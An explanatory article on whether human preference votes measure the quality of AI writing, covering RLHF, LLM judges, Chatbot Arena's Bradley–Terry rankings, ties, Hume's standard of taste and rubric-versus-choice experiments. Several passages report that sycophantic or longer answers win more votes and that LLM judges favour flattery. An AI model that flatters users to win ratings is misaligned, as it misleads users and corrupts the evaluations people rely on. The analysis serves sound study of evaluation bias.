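# Human preference ratings as a measure of AI output quality

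## What a preference rating is and what it is taken to show

Evaluators often judge a language model, an AI system that writes text on request, by showing a person two outputs for the same request and asking which one they prefer. This procedure is called a pairwise comparison, and the person's answer, given without stated criteria, is a preference rating. Researchers use these ratings to rank models, and developers use them to train new ones. Both uses depend on the ratings reflecting the quality of the outputs. How well they do so is disputed, especially for stories and other open-ended writing, where there is no right answer to look up.

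For example, someone might request a story of at most 450 words about a parent's guilt after a loss caused by the parent's own drinking and neglect. In one story, Tom sits on a park bench with a bottle in his jacket, sipping when the joggers are out of view. He once stood drunk in a playground screaming for Bella while other parents gathered up their children, and he still does not know where she is. In the other, Sam slumps in an armchair with whiskey and a stuffed lion, relives the accident that killed his five-year-old daughter, and ends by thinking that he could honour her memory by trying to change. A reader sees the stories labelled Story A and Story B, without titles or authors' names, and clicks the one they enjoyed more.

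Tom's story won a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote Sam's. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) made ten pairs like this one. They had GPT-4o reduce each winning story to a premise and write a new story from only that premise, then had 101 online participants vote on the pairs. GPT-4o's stories received 67% of the 505 votes. Klinge and colleagues don't think this means GPT-4o writes better stories than competition winners, and they warn that asking people which version they like better is not enough to establish artistic value.

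### Judging without an answer key

Most benchmarks for language models do not use human ratings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which checks whether the output equals a recorded answer. Only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching works for a school arithmetic problem, but a story has no recorded answer, and counting the words it shares with a reference story would penalize it for being different. Asking human readers to compare outputs avoids this problem. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers also chose comparison because it is easy and intuitive. People can usually say which of two stories they would rather read, even if they could not say whether one deserves six or seven out of ten.

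Public leaderboards are the most visible use of preference ratings. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, runs one in which people talk to two unnamed models about whatever matters to them and then pick a winner. By June 2026, it covered 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. Companies can also use such comparisons to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI used human comparisons to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and then ranked variants of it by human ratings.

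Preference training, or training on votes, means adjusting a model so that it produces outputs people rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in three stages. Developers first train the model further on selected pairs of requests and good responses. Raters then compare outputs for the same request, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a request and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that raters would tend to choose. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. After the first stage, the votes are the only information about what counts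 as good. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model from the votes without a separate reward model, but it captures equivalent preferences from the same data, according to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025).

Human raters are expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge instead, a language model that reads both outputs and picks the better one. Agreement with human raters depends heavily on the judge and the task. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) compared LLM judges with nine human raters on samples from twelve text generators. One judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation; another's hardly correlated at all. On creative writing, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that 14 models picked the human favourite 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. LLM judges can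 also be biased. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they chose flattering answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for human raters. LLM judges therefore need to be checked against human votes, which still leaves open what the human votes measure.

### Liking, preference and quality

Liking is the pleasure a reader takes in an output. Preference is a choice between outputs, and a reader can prefer one of two stories while liking neither. Quality is how well an output does what that kind of work is meant to do. Liking and quality clearly differ for summaries, because a reader who hasn't read the original can enjoy a summary that gets it wrong. The difference is harder to pin down for fiction, since pleasing the reader is part of a story's purpose, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can know a story's quality apart from people's preferences.

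Still, readers do separate enjoyment from quality. Someone might be moved by Sam's story and vote for it, then tell a friend that Tom's is better written because it leaves the reader to work out what to feel. Klinge and colleagues found something similar. Before voting, each participant chose a definition of "kitsch", and 22 of them chose one that amounts to bad art, meaning poorly written, imitative, banal or boring. When these readers marked GPT-4o's story as the kitschier of a pair, the estimated chance that they nevertheless enjoyed it more was 28.6%. The group is small, and its definition counts being no fun to read as a fault, which ties judged quality to enjoyment. A question purely about craft might well show a larger difference between the two.

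The same click can record different things, depending on the question the rater is asked. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that raters in preference training usually answer something like "how well does this response follow the instructions?" They call the result a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement and distinguish it from what would benefit the rater personally and from what the rater would favour all things considered. A user might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories and still think, on reflection, that nobody should build one.

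### Agreement, accuracy and the odds ratio

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, whether across raters or when the same rater repeats the task, and valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure. Suppose ten raters compare two summaries without opening the source document, and all ten choose the longer one because it looks thorough, even though it contains an invented fact. Their perfect agreement makes the votes a reliable measure of how thorough a summary looks, but not a valid measure of its quality. A single rater's consistency doesn't establish validity either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater will answer consistently when retested, and so will one who always takes the word to mean "emotionally supportive", but their votes measure different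 things.

The difference matters because measurement errors can be random or systematic, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains in a discussion of LLM judges. Random errors cancel as votes accumulate, but a systematic error, which pushes most raters the same way, remains however many people vote. Evaluators also can't simply compare the votes with the truth and subtract the difference. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) stresses that abstract concepts have no universally agreed scores to check a measurement against, so evaluators have to gather new, indirect evidence of validity for each purpose.

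Researchers usually report the size of such an effect as an odds ratio. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. An odds ratio is the number by which some condition multiplies the odds, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising users whether or not they deserve it. Prolific estimates a ratio of 1.12 for a response that is more sycophantic than its rival by one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference). Between equally strong models, this raises the odds of winning from 1 to 1.12 and the chance from 50% to about 53%. Starting from 80%, it raises the odds from 4 to 4.48 and the chance to just under 82%.

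*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages by expert writers with passages that AI models wrote from prompts. Readers with graduate training in creative writing tended to judge the expert passages better written, while general readers tended to favor the AI passages. The odds ratios for judging the AI passage better written were 0.13 and 1.82 respectively, where a ratio below 1 means lower odds.

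Even a bias of three percentage points can mislead when there are many votes, because extra votes reduce random error but not bias. Suppose two models are equally good, but one flatters by one standard deviation more and is therefore expected to win 53% of votes. After 100 votes, the random error on its win rate is about five points, too large to tell 53% from 50%. After 10,000 votes, the random error is half a point. The flattering model's lead is now more than five times the random error, and an analyst who looks only at the statistics will conclude with great confidence that it is the better model.

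### Three views of what a vote shows

One view is that quality is only what readers judge it to be, so there is no separate fact about quality for their ratings to misrepresent. In 1907 the American psychologist Frederic Wells, in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*, had twenty people, most of them graduate students of English at Columbia University, rank ten American authors for general merit and for ten separate qualities such as charm and clearness. He argued that merit is worth measuring only so far as it impresses some group of people, and that unrecognised merit is "not merit at all in any legitimate sense of the term". This view is attractive because anyone who wants to overrule the readers has to explain by what authority. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) gives it some support. It found that distinct communities of readers consistently favour different features of a text, so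 a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

Wells, however, preferred well-informed judges because their rankings varied least, as a biologist would prefer assistants whose measurements varied least. He added that this holds "in the absence of constant error", meaning systematic error. Agreement among the judges cannot show that such error is absent. He relied on the same condition when he found that his raters agreed more about general merit than about the separate qualities, and concluded that we are "more accurate in our opinions than in our reasons for them". That would be a good argument for asking only one overall question if agreement were the same as accuracy.

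Preference training rests on a different view, that a vote is a noisy sign of something real. In the standard method, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, developers treat disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed underlying preference. A common way to write this down is the rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss under the name of Boltzmann rationality. For two outputs A and B with underlying values $U_A$ and $U_B$, it becomes

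$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (U_A - U_B)}}$$

where β stands for how reliably the rater picks the more valuable output. At β = 0 every vote is a coin toss. As β grows, the better output wins almost always. When β times the gap in value equals 1, A wins 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns votes into a leaderboard, has the same form. The formula itself says only that votes follow some underlying value. That this value is quality is a further assumption, and most of the argument is about that assumption.

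Some evidence supports treating preference ratings as a measure of quality. Prolific scored conversations for effectiveness, length and flattery. Votes in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering outnumbered votes in which a less effective but longer or more flattering answer won by about 2.5 to 1. Language models did the scoring, so the ratio depends on how well they judged effectiveness, but it would be surprising if raters responded mainly to surface features. Noise is also to be expected on close calls, which are common. In a sample of 5,000 summary comparisons, Hu and colleagues found that raters were "definitely" sure which summary was better in 30% of cases and would say only "possibly" in 26%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the goal of AI development but still regard the votes as information about what people care about.

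The remaining view is that votes measure something else. Klinge and colleagues hold that enjoyment largely reflects how easily a story reads and how familiar its emotions are. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express no preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings on a 100-point scale, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, they attributed 25 to people having no real opinion. Those 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent. Scores differed that much in about a fifth of all 683 near-repeats in the dataset, although the median of the individual raters' rates was 56%. They also accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that votes probably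 do reflect stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their case is strongest where the content gives raters little to judge or where the values at stake conflict.

### Hume's judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed that beauty is a sentiment in the reader and not a property of the work. But he argued that some qualities in works are suited to produce that sentiment, and that most people detect them badly. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One finds a hint of leather in it and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, reliable critics need good sense, fine perception, practice in the art, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and the standard of taste is "the joint verdict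 of such, wherever they are to be found". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, reading only this late essay misrepresents how closely his aesthetics is connected to the rest of his philosophy.

An ordinary preference test does well on one of Hume's criteria for a good critic, freedom from prejudice, because raters who do not know which story came from a machine cannot favour or punish it for that. It does worse on practice and attention. Hume wanted a critic to read a work more than once, because a first reading brings "a flutter or hurry of thought" and because florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls. Participants in Klinge and colleagues' study spent about 22 minutes on ten stories, and the instructions allowed them to vote before finishing a pair.

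Hume anticipated the question of how to recognise these critics. If good judges are the people who like good work, the standard is circular. He replied that whether someone has practice, good sense and an open mind is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. We can at least test whether such judges agree. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with graduate training agreed on writing quality at 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while general readers agreed at 0.08. The trained readers' agreement is only partial, and it may come from shared schooling as well as sharper perception. Emptying the cask can check a wine-taster's judgment, but for a story Hume could offer only slower checks, such as showing a doubter that a principle they already accept applies here too, or waiting to see whether the work still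 pleases readers in other countries and centuries.

Hume did not expect good judges to agree about everything. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought such differences were blameless and that no standard could settle them. A 60 to 40 vote between two stories may therefore mean that the 40 percent missed something, or that the voters had different but reasonable tastes, and the win rate is the same in both cases.

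## How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena is the best-known public ranking of language models by preference. A research group called LMSYS opened it in April 2023, and it now runs as a company under the name Arena. A visitor types a request, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting. In the version that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described in their paper *Chatbot Arena*, the visitor picks the better answer, calls the pair a tie, or presses a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena computes a score for each model from all the votes.

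Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare answers instead of scoring them out of ten because they could not get thousands of strangers to apply the same scoring standard. Visitors choose what to ask about. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text ranking used 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models (Arena, 2026).

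Arena doesn't count votes cast after the models' names appear, according to its *FAQ*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists further filters. One reduces the number of identical requests from different people, which removes about a tenth of all votes. Another drops conversations in which the visitor tries to identify a model, for instance by asking its name, and a third drops voters whose choices look arbitrary. Arena also gives less weight to battles between models that meet often, so that those models don't dominate the calculation. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Developers may test unreleased models there under code names, which lets them publish only their best result.

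Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, collects votes inside an ordinary chat application. In its *SEAL Showdown* (2025), people chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally asks them to compare two answers. They can decline, but only before seeing either answer. One answer comes from the model they were already using and the other from a model whose identity is hidden. After the vote, the conversation continues from the winning answer. The requests therefore come from people who wanted something done, whereas some Arena visitors are probably making up questions to test the models. People with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the votes, so few votes came from enthusiasts.

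When a comparison starts partway through a conversation, the model already in use may have an advantage because it wrote part of that conversation. Scale adds a term to its calculation to account for this. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it has counted those votes since May. The votes favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena now corrects for both.

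### How closely the crowd matches experts

Chiang and colleagues tested their voters against experts. They drew 160 past battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, and Meta's much weaker Llama 2 13B, and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, judged each battle again without knowing which model was which. They checked factual claims with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Voters and experts chose the same answer between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, while the two experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time on one set and 79.4% on the other. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the disagreement with experts to voters overlooking factual errors.

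Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles whoever was judging. Against Llama 2, voters chose it 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If they had picked it at random at those rates, they would both have picked it in 0.812 × 0.894 = 73% of battles and both rejected it in another 2%, so they would have agreed 75% of the time. They actually agreed 72.8% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for every pair of raters, assuming that each battle had a winner.

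| Raters | Agreement, Llama 2 battles | Expected by chance | Agreement, GPT-3.5 battles | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The evidence that individual votes match expert judgment is fairly weak, but the totals agree better. Voters and experts all put GPT-4 Turbo far ahead of both rivals, though the voters' margin was smaller. Careless voters can still get the order right if their mistakes don't all favor the same model, and this test compared only models of very unequal strength. The experts also relied on fact-checking, which would be little help in judging a story.

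### From Thurstone to Bradley and Terry

People were measuring things by counting choices long before language models existed. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that a person's impressions of an object vary from one occasion to the next, forming a bell curve around a typical value. A person comparing two objects picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The same object nearly always wins if the typical values are far apart, while upsets are common if they are close. Thurstone could therefore estimate how far apart two objects were from how often upsets occurred. The method needs no physical measurement, and he meant it to cover judgments of excellence, such as educators' judgments of school work.

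In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of the same kind with a simpler formula. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo had reached it in 1929 while working on chess tournaments. Each competitor has a strength $b$, and

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b_B - b_A}}$$

This is the rule for noisy votes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, with a model's strength in place of β times its underlying value. Nobody observes the strengths, so a computer searches for the values that together make the recorded votes most probable.

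With two models, the formula only restates the win rate, because $b_A - b_B$ equals the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. With more models, it adds the testable assumption that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. Chiang and colleagues' data provide one test. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its battles with an earlier GPT-4, which is odds of about 2.13, and the earlier GPT-4 won 80% of its battles with Mistral 7B, a small open model, which is odds of 4. Multiplying these gives GPT-4 Turbo odds of 8.5 against Mistral 7B, or a win rate of 89%. In their 144 battles, GPT-4 Turbo won 90%.

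Ranking 427 models is feasible because most of the roughly 91,000 possible pairs can have few votes or none, as long as chains of common opponents connect them. But a single strength per model cannot represent circular preferences. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, by equal margins, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts an even chance in each matchup.

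Chatbot Arena first ranked models with the Elo system from chess, in which ratings change after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Recent games therefore count for more than old ones, which suits a chess player who may be improving but not a fixed version of a model. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update announced a switch to Bradley–Terry, which uses all the votes at once, because it produced significantly more stable ratings.

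### Points and how many votes they need

The published scores still look like chess ratings. Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, and calls this a "purely cosmetic transformation". The 400 belongs to the chess form of the formula, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* and which uses powers of 10 where the version above uses powers of $e$. For strengths in the $e$ version, the multiplier is about 174. Either way,

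$$\text{point gap} = 400 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where $p$ is the stronger model's win rate. A 54% win rate has odds of 54 to 46, or 1.17, whose base-10 logarithm is 0.070, so the gap is 28 points. A 70% win rate gives 147 points. Only gaps carry information, because adding 100 points to every model would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged. Somebody has to pin the scale down, and Scale does so by fixing one model, Llama 4 Maverick, at 1,000.

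Small gaps take many votes to establish. The usual 95% interval around a win rate $p$ measured from $n$ votes extends about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ to either side. For a measured 54%, the interval excludes 50% once $n$ reaches about 600. But a model whose true win rate is 54% will measure below 54% in about half of all samples of that size, so 600 votes would detect the difference only about half the time. An evaluator needs about 1,200 votes for an 80% chance of detecting it.

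The gaps are even smaller at the top of a leaderboard. In Arena's November 2026 ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A seven-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%. If those two models were compared only with each other, it would take about 9,600 votes for the confidence interval around 51% to exclude 50%, and nearly 20,000 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

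Arena publishes a range of possible ranks beside each rank, though many people who quote a leaderboard give only the rank. In one version of the table, the leading model had 1,526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and the next three had 1,522 ± 5, 1,511 ± 6 and 1,507 ± 6. The leader's interval goes down to 1,516. The second and third models' intervals reach above that, to 1,527 and 1,517, but the fourth's stops at 1,513, so the leader's range is 1 to 3. Arena counts two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

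### What happens to ties

Bradley and Terry's formula doesn't cover ties, so evaluators have to decide how to count them. Scale counts a tie as half a win for each side. If A gets 40 of 100 votes, B gets 25 and 35 are ties, splitting the ties gives A a win rate of 57.5%, or a lead of about 53 points. Dropping them gives A 40 of 65 votes, or 62%, and a lead of about 82 points. The choice of rule changes the gap between two models compared only with each other, but not their order. When Arena left ties out of its text ranking, the leading model's score rose from 1,526 to 1,550, and its lead over the fifth-place model grew from 22 points to 27.

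Splitting ties would be right if a tie meant that the two models were equally good. Tang and colleagues doubted this and looked at three sets of Arena battles, in which 30 to 40% of votes were ties. Closeness in rating was a poor predictor of a tie, and the difficulty of the request was a better one. In a sample of 3,000 battles, ties were 37% more likely on the requests that GPT-4.1 rated easiest, presumably because any model can answer them. When Tang and colleagues ignored ties in updating the ratings, the ratings predicted later battles slightly better, by between 0.5% and 3% on average depending on the rating system, even though the predictions still had to cover ties. The most subjective requests produced fewer ties than usual. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks may provoke stronger reactions, which would make stories and poems count for more in a ranking than their share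 of requests.

Scale's two tie buttons are labelled "both good" and "both bad", and either one counts as half a win. A tie between two excellent poems therefore has the same effect on the ranking as a tie between two useless ones.

### What the score leaves out

A ranking built from pairwise votes can put a model first even when few readers like it best. Suppose model X writes dark, strange stories, Y writes warm, funny ones, and B writes competent, bland ones. Of 100 readers, 45 rank them X, B, Y, and another 45 rank them Y, B, X. The remaining 10 put B first and split evenly on the other two. In a comparison of B and X, B gets votes from the 45 readers who prefer Y and the 10 who prefer B, so it wins 55 to 45. It beats Y by the same margin, while X and Y tie. Bradley–Terry fits these results exactly and puts B about 35 points ahead of both rivals. If the readers chose from all three at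 once, B would get 10 votes and the others 45 each.

Some people would say that B deserves to win because it beats every rival one-to-one. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and many consider it the right choice for a group that must settle on a single option. A company choosing one default model for all its customers is in roughly that position, and B disappoints nobody badly. Fiction readers don't need to agree on one option, since each can choose a different book. The score doesn't distinguish B from a more divisive model. A model that 55 readers loved most and 45 liked least would also beat each of its rivals 55 to 45, and would get the same 35-point lead.

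Votes also don't record how strongly people feel. If ten readers compare two stories, six might slightly prefer the first, giving it 7 out of 10 and the second 6. The other four might dislike the first and love the second, giving them 2 and 9. The first story would win the vote 6 to 4, but its average mark would be 5.0 and the second's 7.2. Marks are harder to compare between readers, though, because one reader's 7 may be another's 5. Evaluators who choose votes lose information about strength of feeling but get an answer that means roughly the same thing from everybody.

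The point gap between two models measures how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. For example, readers might split 95 to 5 between two copies of a story, one of which has a spelling mistake in its opening line. That split gives a gap of about 510 points, even though the difference hardly matters to anyone. This is consistent with Thurstone's theory, which defines distance by how reliably people can tell two things apart.

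A single score also averages over all the requests people make, so it depends on the mix of topics. Chiang and colleagues sampled 30 requests from each of several topics and used another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to judge between responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 67% on writing poetry and 53% on recommending films. With more film requests in the mix, the two models would have looked closer. Since November 2025, Arena has published separate rankings by field, including one for writing, literature and language, which is more relevant to an author choosing a model than the overall list.

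### The case for relative scores

The case for ranking by votes is strongest when the alternative is a fixed test. Test questions leak into the text that developers train on, and a high mark may then show only that a model has seen the answers. Arena's requests keep changing. In 2025 the company, then called LMArena, reported that about 70% of each month's requests were new. The requests are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic, they found 600 clusters, the largest with only 1% of the total, and poetry was among the biggest. Votes are also cheap, since visitors vote unpaid in exchange for free access to the models. Voters don't know which model wrote which answer, so a famous company's name wins it no votes.

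There is also good evidence that comparisons stay stable over time while absolute verdicts drift. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions stayed fixed, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, the requests or the site. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who pressed "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Individual voters also pressed it more often over time, and the rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of requests. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to people expecting more as AI models improve.

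In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Asking people for marks out of ten would have made unchanged models appear to get worse, while asking which answer was better would have produced the same ranking throughout. But that ranking would not have shown that more and more people thought neither answer was good enough.

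## What raters are asked and what they are shown

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for the question raters answered or the text they saw, although both can change which output wins. In March 2026, for example, the New York Times published an online quiz, "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", with five pairs of short passages. In each pair, one passage was by a well-known author and the other was by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The title is about skill, but the instruction, reproduced in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, was to "choose the sample you like better". The closing message was about skill again. People who had mostly picked Claude's passages read that this didn't make AI "better" than humans but did suggest that "the gap is closing", according to a comment on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

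### Liking, judging and scoring

An evaluator can ask raters which text they like better, a question about themselves that they can hardly get wrong, or which text is better, in which case each rater has to decide what good writing is. The evaluator can also ask for separate scores, say for plot, style and originality, or provide a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. Separate scores and rubrics give raters less freedom, and the evaluator learns more about the reasons for a verdict if the criteria are the right ones.

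In *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment* (March 2026), Sathya, Huang and Cheng asked readers to rate both how creative a story was and how much they enjoyed it. They had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write twelve stories of 350 to 450 words, covering three topics in four tones. Each tone was meant to push one quality to the extreme: surreal for novelty, melancholic for emotional effect, witty for craft and clinical for following the instructions. Then 115 people recruited online read one story each. They rated its creativity and their enjoyment as soon as they finished, scored it on eleven narrower points such as surprise, empathy and logical coherence, and then rated its creativity again.

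Readers' ratings of creativity and enjoyment had a correlation of 0.76. But when Sathya and colleagues divided the readers into high and low scorers on each question, 16 had found their story creative without enjoying it much, and only 4 had enjoyed a story they found uncreative. The researchers also estimated how much each quality counted towards each rating. Novelty had a weight of 0.31 for creativity and effectively none (−0.03) for enjoyment. Emotional resonance had the largest weight in both ratings, at 0.42 for creativity and 0.51 for enjoyment.

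Novelty counted toward ratings of creativity, though it wasn't the biggest factor, and hardly at all toward enjoyment. The exact weights are not very reliable, partly because it is hard to separate eleven overlapping scores with only 115 readers. The paper's finer breakdown also gives emotional impact far more weight in creativity than in enjoyment, which fits poorly with its main claim that enjoyment depends on emotional resonance. The safer finding is that some readers gave a story credit for originality even though they hadn't enjoyed it, which a test that asks only about liking would miss.

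After scoring the eleven points, 41 readers raised their creativity rating. They had enjoyed their stories less than the 56 readers whose creativity rating stayed the same, with average enjoyment ratings of 3.25 and 4.74. Sathya and colleagues describe this as reflection reducing enjoyment, but the readers had rated their enjoyment before they reflected, so reflection can't have lowered it. It seems more likely that the detailed questions made people who disliked a story notice what the story was meant to do.

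Raters who are asked for separate scores may not judge each quality separately. A rater who has already decided that a story is good may give higher scores to its dialogue, plot and style alike, which is known as the halo effect. In Prolific's HUMAINE study, one overall impression dominated the separate scores. The readers in the Kyoto study gave their overall ratings first, which may have encouraged them to score the details to match.

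Few experiments change only the wording of the question. Sathya and colleagues asked everyone the same questions in the same order. Klinge and colleagues asked their participants about both kitsch and enjoyment, but they didn't ask half of them "which do you enjoy more?" and the other half "which is better written?" Such an experiment would be cheap to run with stories, and without it nobody can say how often raters would pick different winners depending on the question. The evidence on whether raters should choose between outputs or score them is much better.

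### Choosing against scoring

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work in both ways. The 30 tasks came from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. One asked for a contract clause more favourable to the client, another for a list of questions for prospective jurors. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of ten.

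To compare the two methods, the researchers needed to know which outputs were better without relying on either method, so they varied the quality deliberately. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write each piece at one of three levels, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and applied the level to depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity all at once. They generated 50 versions of each piece at each level, so two lawyers rarely judged the same text. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice confirmed that the variation resembled what one might see in the work of junior colleagues.

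Each lawyer did the tasks in random order, alternating between the two methods. On one task they scored three outputs, one from each level, against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The rubric awarded points for what a good answer should contain and deducted them for faults such as invented facts. On the next task they compared three outputs two at a time and chose a winner each time. The instructions didn't allow ties and told the lawyers to go with a slight preference even if it felt like a coin toss. In total, they gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

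The lawyers' choices recovered the intended order of the three levels far better than their rubric scores did. For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments into a ranking and computed its rank correlation with the intended order. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The average correlation over the 30 tasks was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. Choosing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per choice against 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

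The advantage of choices over rubric scores was smaller for an individual lawyer. A single choice favoured the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling helped choices so much because there were about 17 of them for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time. The pooled choices put 82 of the 90 pairs of levels (91%) in the intended order. The pooled rubric scores did so for 51 pairs, which is close to chance. Collecting more rubric scores might not help, because criteria that don't reward what separates the levels cause a systematic error.

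The rubrics mostly failed to distinguish between the outputs. When the researchers compared two outputs on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent outputs got more points than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. Some rubrics had only two or three criteria. On an item about naming the right filing form, for example, a memo would get the same point for a bare mention as for a careful explanation, while a lawyer comparing two such memos could see which was more useful. Better rubrics might narrow this gap. In the five rubrics that the researchers examined closely, most items were about completeness.

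The lawyers with 20 or more years of experience chose the higher level only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been careless, or they may have disagreed that an output Claude had written under the instruction "excellent" was the better legal work. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because its only standard of quality is the intended order.

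### Reversing the lengths

The intended order was also weak because outputs from the higher levels were longer. The typical excellent output had about twice as many words as the intermediate one for the same task, and a rater who always picked the longer text would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The lawyers matched it 66.9% of the time, so they were clearly not doing that, but length could still have swayed many of their choices.

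Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the lengths reversed. Yang and colleagues kept the excellent output and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, aiming to make it as much longer than the excellent output as it had previously been shorter. For instance, if the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker memo would have about 2,000. The win rate of the excellent outputs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now tended to prefer the output designed to be worse.

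A simple model separates the effect of length from everything else. Suppose that being longer adds $L$ percentage points to the excellent output's win rate, that being shorter takes away the same amount, and that its other advantages add $Q$ points both times. Then

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

which gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$. The excellent outputs originally won 20.3 points more often than chance, and 13.3 of those points, or about 66%, went with length. The estimate is rough because it rests on 12 people. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

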